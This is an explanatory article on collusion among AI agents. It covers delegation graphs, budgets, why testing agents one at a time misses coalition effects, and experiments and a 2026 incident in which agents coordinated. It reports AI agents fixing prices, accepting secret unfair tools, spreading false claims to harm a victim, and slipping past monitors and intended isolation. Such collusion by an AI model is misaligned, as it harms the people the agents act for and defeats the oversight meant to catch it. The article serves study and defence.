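# Detecting and limiting collusion among AI agents through delegation structure and resource limits

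## What are collusion, delegation and budgets among AI agents?

Collusion among AI agents is cooperation between two or more AI systems against the interests or rules of the people and organisations they act for. Firms have long fixed prices and rigged bids, and employees sometimes work together to get around a control that would have stopped each of them alone. Collusion is now a concern for AI systems because they pass tasks, access rights and spending limits to one another, often with no person reading their exchanges. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion as one of the three basic ways multi-agent systems fail, alongside miscoordination (agents with the same goal get in each other's way) and conflict (agents with partly different goals end up worse off than they needed to). Much of the technical work on collusion dates from 2026, appears in preprints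 and has had little testing in real organisations. It draws on the economics of cartels and on access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what.

### Agents and orchestrators

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. A tool is any function that the model can call through the software, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment. The model produces only text, so when it writes a well-formed request to pay 400 to a supplier, the software makes the payment and returns the result to the model as new input.

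A system can check a model's request before executing it, without relying on the model to behave well. In *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026), a design for access control among agents that delegate to one another, a separate program intercepts each request and executes it only if a fixed policy permits it.

Agents can also call other agents. Usually, an orchestrating agent receives a large task, splits it into parts, hands each part to a sub-agent and assembles the results. Each sub-agent works from its own context (the text it has received and produced so far), so two copies of one model can have different information and behave as separate agents. Coding assistants already work this way, but the arrangement is less common elsewhere. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 businesses rarely connected agents across departments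 on purpose. Their agents were more likely to encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and codebases.

### Who may do what, and how much

A principal is the person, organisation or agent on whose behalf an agent acts. A sub-agent's principal is the orchestrator, which in turn acts for a human or a company. Delegation means handing over a task together with some of the authority needed to do it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) models delegation on how the law treats a person who appoints a representative, and allows conditions on the authority granted. These may restrict it to one region, limit the number of further delegations, or require several principals to approve it.

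A permission is a right to perform a given action on a given resource. It can be very narrow. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read certain rows of a dataset and do nothing else with it.

Authority is wider than permission because it covers everything an agent can bring about, including through other agents. In what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, an agent that may not perform an action asks one that may, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. According to Reid and colleagues, language models are prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question whether the sender of an instruction had the right to give it. An agent without permission to make payments may therefore still have considerable authority over them.

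A delegation graph records these grants. Khan and Syed define its points as principals (people, services and agents), with an arrow from *u* to *v* whenever *u* has delegated some authority to *v*. Each arrow carries a scope, the set of operations that the grant covers. When authority passes to an agent along several arrows, the agent may do only what every arrow on the path allows, so its bound *D* lies within the intersection of the scopes. For example, if an orchestrator may read and write a file but delegates only reading, its sub-agent may only read. Khan and Syed distinguish *D* from *E(t)*, the operations that the agent may actually use at time *t*, and require that *E(t)* ⊆ *D* at all times. If an attacker takes over the orchestrator at noon, the policy can also suspend the sub-agent's permission to read, even though the sub-agent's credentials are still valid.

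The arrows represent only authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns against confusing them with the flow of information, which needs a separate graph. An agent may get its permissions from one principal but still act on text from an inbox, a web page or a file that another agent wrote.

A budget limits how much agents can do or use, while a permission limits what kinds of actions they can take. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each session a budget of six ceilings, including ceilings on the depth of onward delegation, irreversible effects and computing cost. The agents cannot renegotiate these ceilings, which can only fall as authority passes down the chain. An agent-scoped budget caps what one agent uses or does, and a resource-scoped budget caps what all agents together take from a resource.

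### A purchasing department with five agents

Suppose a human head of purchasing runs her department with five agents. The record agent adds suppliers and their bank details to a register. The approval agent approves or rejects invoices. Three payment agents pay approved invoices from a single company account, and each may pay out at most 1,000 a day. The payment software releases money only if the invoice carries an approval and the payee is in the register. Invoices arrive in a shared inbox that anyone with the address can write to, including the agents.

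The delegation graph has six points, the head of purchasing and five agents, with an arrow from the head to each agent. The record agent's arrow has the scope "add suppliers to the register", and the approval agent's arrow has the scope "approve or reject invoices". Each payment agent's arrow has the scope "pay approved invoices from the account, up to 1,000 a day". No arrows run between agents because none of them has delegated anything. Information still passes between them, since the approval agent reads what the record agent wrote and the payment agents read the approvals.

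Each grant would pass a review. The record agent needs to write to the register and cannot move money. The approval agent cannot choose which bank account an invoice is paid into. A payment agent that goes wrong can lose at most 1,000 a day, and only on approved invoices. The arrangement also follows separation of duty, the rule that a sensitive operation must require more than one party. Reid and colleagues list this rule among the habits of human organisations that carry over to agents.

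Together, these permissions allow payments to a supplier that does not exist. The record agent enters the supplier with a bank account of someone's choosing. An invoice in the supplier's name arrives in the inbox, the approval agent approves it, and a payment agent sends 1,000. If the other two payment agents do the same, 3,000 leaves the account that day and another 3,000 the next, with every agent acting within its permissions.

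A coalition is any group of two or more agents, whether or not they have agreed on anything. The record agent, the approval agent and one payment agent form a coalition that can pay an invented supplier. Without the payment agent, the other two can produce an approved invoice but cannot pay it. Without the record agent, the other two can pay a false invoice, but only to a supplier already in the register. The payment to the invented supplier is a coalition effect, meaning an outcome that the group can bring about but no member could alone.

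### Agreement, tacit coordination and accident

Agents can move the money out of the account in quite different ways. They may agree to do it, with one proposing the scheme in a message, others accepting, and each doing its part. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a case from a simulated business. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". In discussing collusion over message boards, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite the incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face in *COLOSSEUM*, a framework for auditing groups of agents. Agents may also use coded language, which makes their agreement harder to find, but they still exchange messages.

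"Agree" and "collude" describe behaviour here. Reid and colleagues also use such words for outputs that would count as planning or negotiating if a person had produced them, without claiming that the system has intentions as people do.

In tacit coordination, agents exchange no messages. Each agent watches what the others do and adapts, and the group settles into a pattern that benefits its members and harms someone else. In pricing, the standard example, a seller's agent learns that rivals match every price cut and tend to follow a price rise, so it stops cutting prices, and the other agents do the same. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after algorithmic pricing was introduced, although the algorithms had no explicit channel between them. Those algorithms were not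 language models, but *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which language model agents that competed by choosing how much to sell divided up the market without being told to.

Something similar could happen in the purchasing department if the company scored its agents by the number of invoices they cleared. The record agent would find in its logs that suppliers with little paperwork still pass approval, and would ask for less. The approval agent would find that nobody reverses its approvals of registered suppliers, and would check them less closely. Both scores would rise. Eventually a fake supplier would get through without either agent having sent a message about it.

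The payment can also be an accidental result of how the agents work together. A fraudster sends the record agent a convincing registration form. The approval agent takes the resulting register entry as proof that the supplier is real, and the payment agent takes the approval as proof that the money is due. All three agents follow their instructions, and none of them gains anything. Reid and colleagues use the term diffuse causation for harm that comes from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Their report also describes a team of agents that share a pool of credits for an online service. Each agent draws on the pool whenever that helps its own task, so the credits run out well before the daily reset and all the tasks stall. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes the smallest case, in which a forbidden result requires two capabilities and two agents hold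 one each. Neither agent can reach the result alone, but the pair can, even without any adversarial design.

An investigator would look for messages if the agents had agreed to collude, and for mutual adjustment over time if they had coordinated tacitly. If the payment was an accident, there is no colluder to find. The same permissions made the payment possible in all three cases, so an analysis of permissions covers all of them but can't show which one occurred.

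### When cooperation counts as collusion

Suppose a genuine supplier sends an invoice for 2,700. One payment agent messages two others to suggest that each of the three pay 900, and they do. If the head of purchasing set the limit of 1,000 to spread the work evenly, this is the teamwork she wanted. If she set it so that any larger payment would come to her, the agents have combined to get around her rule, even though the messages and ledger entries are the same as in the first case.

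*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts human countermeasures into five families, from sanctions to governance, and defines collusion as undesired cooperative behaviour. It does not specify who must find the behaviour undesirable. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion as agents acting to benefit jointly at a victim's expense, as reported in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026). Foxabbott and colleagues do not require secrecy or intention, reasoning that the harm exists with or without them.

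Nakamura and colleagues measure collusion against the objective that the designer gave the whole system. A coalition is Δ-collusive if its choices leave that objective at least Δ below the level reached in normal operation. An auditor can compute this shortfall, but also needs other evidence, because a merely incompetent coalition can meet the same definition. Nakamura and colleagues also examine the agents' conversations, but these can mislead too, since agents that planned collusion in text often went on to choose harmless actions.

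In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, one reader argues that collusion is a secret agreement. Agents dividing up a coding task would willingly tell an outsider what they are doing, while agents using a hidden message board would not. Secrecy is a useful warning sign, but requiring it would exclude the petrol stations, which display their prices publicly. The same comment contains a better case for treating collusion as relative to someone. A monitoring agent that keeps quiet about another agent's misconduct is both cooperating with that agent and colluding against the user.

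Collusion can even benefit the people an agent acts for. When pricing agents keep prices high, their sellers earn more because customers pay more, as Reid and colleagues point out. But the agents are breaking the marketplace's rule against price-fixing, which the sellers accepted when they joined. A charge of collusion therefore has to name the interest harmed or the rule broken.

Reading agents' messages often does not reveal whether they are colluding. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) reports that language-model agents could find willing partners through clues in ordinary public discussion, and that monitors with access to the full conversation missed many of these approaches. A stricter monitor may also flag legitimate collaboration.

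Before any of her agents misbehaves, the head of purchasing can work out which groups of them could do harm and how much. Under the current permissions, a group can pay an invented supplier only if it includes the record agent, the approval agent and at least one payment agent. The budgets let such a group take 1,000 a day with one payment agent and 3,000 with all three, because she has set limits only on individual agents, not on the account as a whole.

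## Why does testing each agent alone not rule out collusion?

A reviewer could examine each of the five purchasing agents separately and correctly conclude that none of them can pay an invented supplier alone, even though three of them together can. Spera proves this as a theorem about what agents are able to do, leaving aside whether they will do it. Tests of how agents behave have further gaps, which come from what the tester leaves out of the test.

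### Capabilities that combine

Spera's model starts with a finite set *V* of capabilities, which are anything a system can do, such as querying a database or booking a flight. A rule (*S*, *T*) means that a system holding every capability in *S* also gains those in *T*. These rules form a directed hypergraph, where, unlike in an ordinary graph, one arrow can start from several points. In this model, a system never loses a capability, even after using it.

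The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything a system can get by starting from *A* and applying the rules until they yield nothing new. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains *A* and that, for every rule (*S*, *T*), contains *T* whenever it contains *S*. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, the system starts with two capabilities, parsing the traveller's request and reading the traveller's profile. Parsing the request unlocks flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The two searches and the profile together unlock price optimisation. The closure, reached after five rounds, contains all twelve capabilities in the example. The last to be unlocked is a discounted bundle, which requires flight booking, hotel booking and travel insurance together.

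The designer then names a forbidden set *F* of capabilities that nobody should obtain. A set *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains nothing from *F*. Spera proves that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The smallest case has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and a single rule, ({*u*₁, *u*₂}, {*f*}). One agent holds *u*₁ and another holds *u*₂.

| Capabilities held | Closure | Safe? |
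|---|---|---|
| {*u*₁} | {*u*₁}, because the rule also needs *u*₂ | Yes |
| {*u*₂} | {*u*₂}, because the rule also needs *u*₁ | Yes |
| {*u*₁, *u*₂} | {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*} | No |

In the purchasing department, the corresponding rule needs three capabilities, one each from the record agent, the approval agent and a payment agent. Every pair of agents is therefore safe too, so a reviewer who tested pairs as well as single agents would still find nothing unsafe.

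Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logic programs behave the same way, and security researchers have studied for decades how an attacker can combine rights to gain more. He applies the result to AI agents and offers some evidence that joint requirements are common. In 900 multi-tool task records from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The same research team processed both datasets, and the steps were ordinary rather than forbidden, so the figure doesn't show how often dangerous combinations arise.

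Spera also presents a proof of a false claim, that each added capability enlarges the closure by less as the set grows. His three-capability example is a counterexample, because adding *u*₂ to an empty set enlarges the closure by one, while adding it to {*u*₁} enlarges it by two. The theorem about unsafe unions does not depend on this claim.

### Why arrows between pairs miss the failure

In an ordinary dependency graph, an arrow from *u* to *v* means that having *u* is enough to get *v*. Anything that *A* and *B* can reach together can therefore be reached by a path from a single capability in *A* or *B*. So cl(*A* ∪ *B*) = cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*), and the union of two safe sets is always safe.

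No choice of arrows can reproduce the three-capability example. An arrow from *u*₁ to *f* would make the first agent unsafe by itself, and an arrow from *u*₂ to *f* would do the same to the second. With neither arrow, the two agents together cannot reach *f*.

If an auditor draws such a graph of the purchasing department with an arrow from "add suppliers" to "pay an invented supplier", it wrongly shows that the record agent can do this alone, but if she leaves the arrow out, she misses what the group can do together. As Spera concedes, she could add an artificial point meaning "holds all three capabilities", but she would have to know about the combination first. A hypergraph has the same weakness, since it misses any combination that isn't in its list of rules.

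The department's delegation graph doesn't contain the missing rule either, because the rule comes from conditions built into the payment software, not from any grant of authority.

### Secure components that fail when connected

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem in the 1980s when working on machines that held both secret and public data. They wanted to stop users with low clearance from learning anything about what users with high clearance were doing. One precise version of this goal is noninterference, the condition that secret activity must not affect what low-clearance users observe. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, examined whether systems that each meet such a condition still meet it when connected.

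In *A General Theory of Security Properties*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) informally state McCullough's condition for systems whose behaviour is not fully predictable. If we insert or delete secret inputs in any possible run of the system, we must be able to get another possible run by adjusting only the secret outputs. A low-clearance user sees the same public events in both runs and so cannot tell which secret inputs occurred.

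A component can satisfy this condition and still leak secrets once it is wired into a system. Suppose a device takes two secret bits, *H*₁ and *H*₂, and generates a random bit *R*. It publishes *L* = *H*₁ ⊕ *H*₂ ⊕ *R*, where ⊕ is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, and sends *R* to a secret output. Since *R* is random and secret, *L* reveals nothing to the public about *H*₁ or *H*₂. Now suppose someone connects the secret output to the second secret input, so that *H*₂ = *R*. The two copies of *R* cancel, so *L* = *H*₁ ⊕ *R* ⊕ *R* = *H*₁, and the device publishes a secret bit even though the device itself has not changed.

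The problem comes from the feedback loop. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives connection as long as there is no feedback, meaning that no component's output returns to its own input, directly or through other components. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found a similar pattern across a family of confidentiality properties, which generally survive connection in a chain but not feedback. Groups of agents have a lot of feedback. For example, the approval agent may ask the record agent about a supplier, read the answer and ask again.

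Some stricter properties do survive when systems are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. If all the connected parts of a system have this property, the whole system has it too. McLean shows that separability, which forbids any interaction between secret and public activity, survives even feedback. But separability is very demanding. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) point out that any dependence of secret events on public ones violates it, so a system that archives public events on a secret device would fail, although it leaks nothing. An agent that ignored every other agent would meet a comparable standard but be of little use in a team.

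These theorems concern confidentiality, and they apply to components with an exact description of every possible run. Language models have no such description, so the theorems cannot certify a group of agents. But they show that careful checks of each component can miss a fault in the connections between components.

### Loyal agents and poor results

A third argument comes from game theory. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations in which each principal has one agent and only the agents act. For each agent, it defines individual alignment (how closely the agent's preferences match its principal's) and individual capability (how close the agent comes to the best available response to the others). For the group, it defines collective alignment (how similar the agents' preferences are) and collective capability (how well the agents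 avoid the losses that their separate incentives would cause). Any of the four measures can take any value from 0 to 1 while the other three stay fixed.

Agents can each score perfectly when tested alone and still lose almost all of their principals' welfare when they act together. Suppose two agents each choose whether to share a resource or grab it, and each agent wants exactly what its principal wants. If both share, each principal gets 0.99. If both grab, each gets 0.01. If only one grabs, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. Grabbing is always better for an agent's own principal, who gets 1 instead of 0.99 if the other agent shares, and 0.01 instead of 0 if the other agent grabs. Two loyal and competent agents therefore both grab, and average welfare is 0.01 instead of 0.99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such games exist for any loss smaller than the full range of possible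 welfare.

An observer cannot work out how well agents would do together from watching them only alone, or how well they would do alone from watching them only together. Estimating both kinds of capability requires observing the agents in both settings.

Their subject is failed cooperation, though, and collusion is cooperation that succeeds at someone else's expense. Two sellers' agents that keep prices high could score well on collective capability, because the customers have no agent in the game and their losses are not counted. A high collective score is therefore no evidence against collusion. But as with failed cooperation, individual scores, however good, do not determine how a group performs.

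### What an isolated test leaves out

Suppose a tester gives the approval agent a hundred invoices, some of them false, and a supplier register that the tester has filled in honestly. The agent checks each invoice against the register and rejects every false one. In the department, the record agent fills in the register. If it enters an invented supplier, the approval agent will make the same check and approve that supplier's false invoice. The agent's perfect score depended on an honest register, which the tester had supplied in the record agent's place without noticing that this affected the result.

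An isolated test also lacks a shared channel. If no other agent reads the inbox, an agent inclined to collude has nobody to propose a scheme to or accept one from, so the test can't reveal that inclination. The test also leaves out pooled resources. A tester who gives a payment agent its own account will record that agent's daily limit as the worst loss, even though three payment agents share one account in the department.

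Agents in a group also adapt their messages to each other's replies. A test script records a refusal and moves on to the next item, but another agent can read the refusal, change its story and keep asking. The tested agent's output then shapes its next input, so a list of prompts fixed in advance cannot include those inputs. Tacit coordination requires many rounds of mutual adjustment, so a short test with fixed inputs would miss it even if the agent were willing to coordinate.

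Testers can recreate some of the interaction that is missing when an agent is tested alone by having a person or a second model play its partner. The result then applies to partners similar to the one they used.

### When assurance about one agent is enough

A good counterargument is that other agents can influence an agent only through its inputs, which include messages, files and tool results. If an agent refuses its part in a scheme under every possible input, it will also refuse when working with other agents, and any scheme that needs its part will fail. One such agent can protect the whole department. For example, if the record agent never registers a supplier that doesn't exist, no group of agents can pay one. A payment agent that never joins in offers much less protection, because two others can do the same job.

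The reply is correct, but a finite test does not establish its premise, because it covers only some of the inputs an agent could receive. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, even without counting anything the agent has read earlier. Most are gibberish, but no tester can list all the ones that matter.

An agent must also recognise its part in a fraud before it can refuse. The payment agent receives an approved invoice from a registered supplier. If the record agent and the approval agent have done their parts in the fraud, the payment agent's inputs can be identical to those for a legitimate payment, and it cannot refuse one without refusing the other.

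In some arrangements, assurance about individual components is enough. If no rule leading to the forbidden outcome needs more than one capability, safe agents form safe groups, by the argument about ordinary graphs. The same holds if every route to the outcome needs a capability that no agent has. For example, if only the head of purchasing could add suppliers, her agents could approve and pay as much as their permissions allow but could not invent a supplier. Similarly, a rule that withholds *u*₁ from every agent would repair Spera's own example, so his claim that better component design cannot repair the failure is too strong. His theorem shows that checking only whether each component is safe by itself can fail.

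The refusal can also come from ordinary software. Suppose the register accepts a new supplier only after matching its name and bank account against an external record that the agents cannot alter. Engineers can sometimes prove that a short program enforces this rule for every input. If they can, the agents' willingness to collude matters less, though the check still depends on the external record being correct.

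In *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, a technical report for the US National Computer Security Center, Tinto (1992) recommends working from the top down. The designer starts with the policy for the whole system, derives a requirement for each component, tests each component against its requirement, and then checks that the components together enforce the policy. Tinto's example of the reverse order is connecting a video recorder, a carburettor and a toaster and then asking what policy they enforce. In the purchasing department, "no payment to an invented supplier" would become a specific duty of the record agent, which would give a test of that agent a clear target, but the designer would still need to check the whole system.

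### How far group tests reach

Testing agents in groups gives them the partners they lack when tested alone, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. The table shows the number of groups for twenty agents and the total runs required at 300 runs per group.

| Agents in the group | Number of groups | Runs at 300 per group |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 190 | 57,000 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 342,000 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 1,453,500 |

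There are 1,048,555 groups of two or more in all. Where the question is only what agents are able to do, a single calculation may cover every one of them. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), a follow-up to Spera's paper, restates his result that every subset of a safe set is safe. If all twenty agents together cannot reach a forbidden capability, no smaller group can. (If they can reach it, a further criterion of Spera's identifies the coalitions responsible.)

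Twenty agents may behave well together because one of them would report the others, even though two of them left alone would collude. Finding no collusion in the full group therefore does not rule it out in smaller groups, and finding none in any pair does not rule it out in groups of three.

Even for one group, a clean record only puts an upper bound on how often the group colludes. Suppose it colludes in a fraction *p* of runs and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no collusion in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A group that colluded in 1% of runs would pass such a test about one time in twenty, so 300 clean runs bound the rate at roughly 1% with 95% confidence. If the department ran the same task 1,000 times a day, a 1% rate would mean about ten runs with collusion a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about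 30,000 clean runs.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble later use. Three hundred near-identical runs with the same invoice provide much less information than 300 varied ones, and if the agents keep memories between runs, an early run can influence a later one. The bound applies only to the models, tools, partners and tasks in the test, so replacing a model or opening a new channel requires new evidence. Tinto raised a related doubt about the older practice of attacking a system, patching the flaws and attacking again. When the testers stop finding flaws, the system may be sound, or they may have run out of skill or patience. With agents, the tester also has to supply partners that can draw the others into a scheme, and 300 clean runs with clumsy partners provide little evidence of how the agents would behave with a persuasive one.

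## What have agents done when they were put together?

Two research groups have run experiments that gave agents partners and a chance to work against others. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found partners that nobody had meant them to have. The experiments can measure how readily agents collude under conditions the researchers choose. The OpenAI incident has no control group, but its agents acted on real systems.

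### Six engineers and a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues test groups of agents on tasks with one shared goal. In one task, six agents act for software engineers who must divide up a list of tickets (small pieces of work on a codebase). Each agent knows its own engineer's skills and free hours. The agents take turns sending messages, and then each claims at most one ticket. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the claimed tickets. It falls with the cost of the work, which is higher for an engineer without the right skills, and whenever two agents claim the same ticket.

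The scoring formula is explicit and each agent chooses only once, so the researchers can calculate how any other choice would have turned out without running the models again. They use this to measure regret, the reward that a team or an agent missed. Overall regret is the team's shortfall from its best possible score. For a single agent *i*, regret is

δᵢ = (best reward open to *i* if nobody else changes their choice) − (reward that *i* received).

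Coalition advantage is the mean regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the mean regret of those inside it. Suppose two agents form a coalition and have regrets of 0 and 1, while the other four have regrets of 2, 3, 3 and 4. The means are 0.5 and 3, so the coalition advantage is 2.5.

A pair can also come out ahead by luck if the tickets happen to suit it, so the researchers run the same problem with and without a private channel. In the control run, all the agents talk on one public channel. In the other, two agents picked at random also share a private channel, with no hint in their instructions to use it against anyone. In a further condition, the researchers tell the pair to maximise its own joint reward. A separate language model reads the conversations and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

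| Change from the control run | Private channel only | Private channel and an instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models with a collusion rating at least 1 point higher | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models show a propensity to collude when they get a private channel, but their own statistical test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Coalition advantage was higher with the channel in 11 of 19 models, and about half would show an increase by chance if the channel had no effect. Averaged over all the models, the advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true change could well be zero.

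The collusion rating rose by 0.51 points (0.35 to 0.71). That is a small increase on a scale where 1 means very weak hints and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one private message the researchers quote, an agent claims a ticket, suggests that its partner take a different one and proposes that they avoid duplicates, which seems like an ordinary way to divide work.

One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show an effect on actions. When it was tested on 50 set-ups instead of 10, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). The researchers picked this model because its effect was already large in the first runs, which tends to inflate an estimate, and they call the result exploratory. A private channel also gives two agents more room to talk, and the effect of this can't be separated from the effect of secrecy in this design.

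### Collusion on paper

When the researchers told pairs of agents to favour themselves, many pairs made plans that gave them no advantage. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". Two agents might agree in private to steer the others away from the attractive tickets, then claim tickets that left them no better off than anyone else.

The researchers attributed the failure of Kimi-K2's colluding pairs to poor coordination, rather than to other agents taking the good tickets first. When the colluding agents were allowed to choose before everyone else, their results hardly improved, because they didn't take the better tickets that were available. A plain request to maximise the pair's reward raised coalition advantage more than elaborate instructions that encouraged deception and manipulation.

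Across the 19 models, how collusive the talk sounded had no clear relation to how much the pair gained. The correlation was −0.24 when the pair had only the private channel and −0.14 when they had the instruction, and neither differs reliably from zero. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation.

The language model's ratings are imperfect. Three people also rated 36 of the transcripts, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the model's was 0.67 for whether collusion had occurred and about 0.4 for the two questions about influencing or manipulating other agents.

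Testing a ticket-choosing agent alone could not measure its regret properly, because the best ticket for one agent depends on which tickets the others claim.

### Who can talk to whom, and who controls what

The shape of the communication network also matters. In a meeting-scheduling task, Nakamura et al. had some agents spread the false claim that a colleague was away all week. They compared several networks, including a complete network (every agent can talk to every other), a star (all messages pass through one agent) and a path (the agents form a line and each talks only to its neighbours).

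When all the liars named the same victim, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars on most networks. The liars did more damage to the schedule as a whole when each named a different victim, although belief in the individual claims often stayed low on the complete and star networks. In those networks, every agent was at most two steps from every other and could check a claim with someone nearby. The complete network also made the team less susceptible to the private channel in the ticket task.

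Persuasion sometimes backfired. Colluders who claimed authority or traded favours could end up with more than two and a half times the regret of those who did neither, because both colluders went for the same ticket. Each of these comparisons used only five random set-ups, so the exact factors deserve little weight.

Coalition members' permissions mattered more in a hospital task, where most agents run departments and one distributes supplies to them. The researchers told some coalitions to damage the hospitals' performance even if this hurt their own results. Coalitions that included the supply agent raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, against roughly 0.04 to 0.09 in normal operation. Coalitions of departments alone reached 0.13 to 0.20 with GPT models and only 0.07 with Kimi-K2. These coalitions had the same goal but fewer ways to do harm, although the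 researchers also tailored some instructions to each agent's role.

Two countermeasures worked in small trials. In one, a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition talk to the whole team, which cut the coalition advantage of instructed pairs from 3.8 to 0.4 over 40 paired runs. In the other, every agent received a reliable record of the victim's availability, and the number of agents that accepted the false claim fell from 8 of 40 to none.

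### Accepting an unfair tool

In the ticket task, the researchers gave agents the private channel, but Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, asked agents whether they wanted one. Their agents play two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, a player lays one to three cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge runs a higher risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players pick apples for points, but the apples stop growing if nobody spends time cleaning a polluted river. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five steps.

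The researchers offer a player one of two tools. The secret channel lets the player exchange private messages with a partner, and the secret hint gives both partners strategic advice that the others don't get. The researchers tell the player that the tool is secret and unfair to the other players, and refusing carries no penalty. A player that accepts the tool chooses a partner, and the tool becomes active only if the partner also agrees.

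As a control, the researchers offered two useful tools, for analysis and guidance, that were available to all players on equal terms. The table gives the percentage of offers accepted and, for the unfair tools, the percentage that led to an active alliance. Small models received each unfair offer 500 times and the others 100 times.

| Model | Secret channel: accepted / active | Secret hint: accepted / active | Fair tools: accepted |
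|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven open-weight models | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 / 99 | 98 / 97 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 3 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 / 23 | 100 / 5 | 95–96 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

Ten of the twelve models accepted nearly every offer, whether fair or unfair. An explicit warning did not deter them from the unfair offers. However, they may accept almost any useful tool, so the comparison doesn't show that an unfair advantage attracted them. Of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down both kinds of offer, and only Qwen2.5-72B distinguished between them.

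The refusals also depended on wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same secret tools neutrally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the tools under neutral wording. Accepting a neutrally described tool is weaker evidence of willingness to collude, because an agent can refuse a tool for being unfair only if it can tell that the tool is unfair. But tools are seldom labeled unfair in ordinary use, so a refusal that depends on the label offers little protection.

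Instructions to win explain part of the result for some models. Without an explicit instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint only 14% of the time but still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate fell to 24% for the hint and 68% for the channel. All eight open-weight models behaved as before.

Four small open-weight models then continued playing with the tools. Alliance members coordinated against the other players, and the score gap between the two groups lasted. These games used only three random seeds. The hint for Liar's Bar also included an instruction not to challenge one's partner, so agents in that condition were partly doing what they were told. In the channel condition, the agents wrote their own messages.

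A tester could measure how readily an agent accepts offers by prompting it alone, but whether an alliance forms also depends on the other agents. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, yet few of its alliances became active because it usually invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always refused. The figures imply that all its other proposals succeeded. With more willing partners, it would presumably have formed far more alliances.

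Both experiments measure how susceptible agents are to collusion, not how often they collude in ordinary use. The researchers supplied the partner and the communication channel, and in some conditions the motive.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The agents in the July 2026 incident had no such help. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks, and meant each agent to work in isolation. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw.

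*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest public account of what agents have done when put together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. All three read the agents' messages and their chains of thought, the text in which a model works out what to do. Statements about what an agent believed or wanted refer to its chain of thought.

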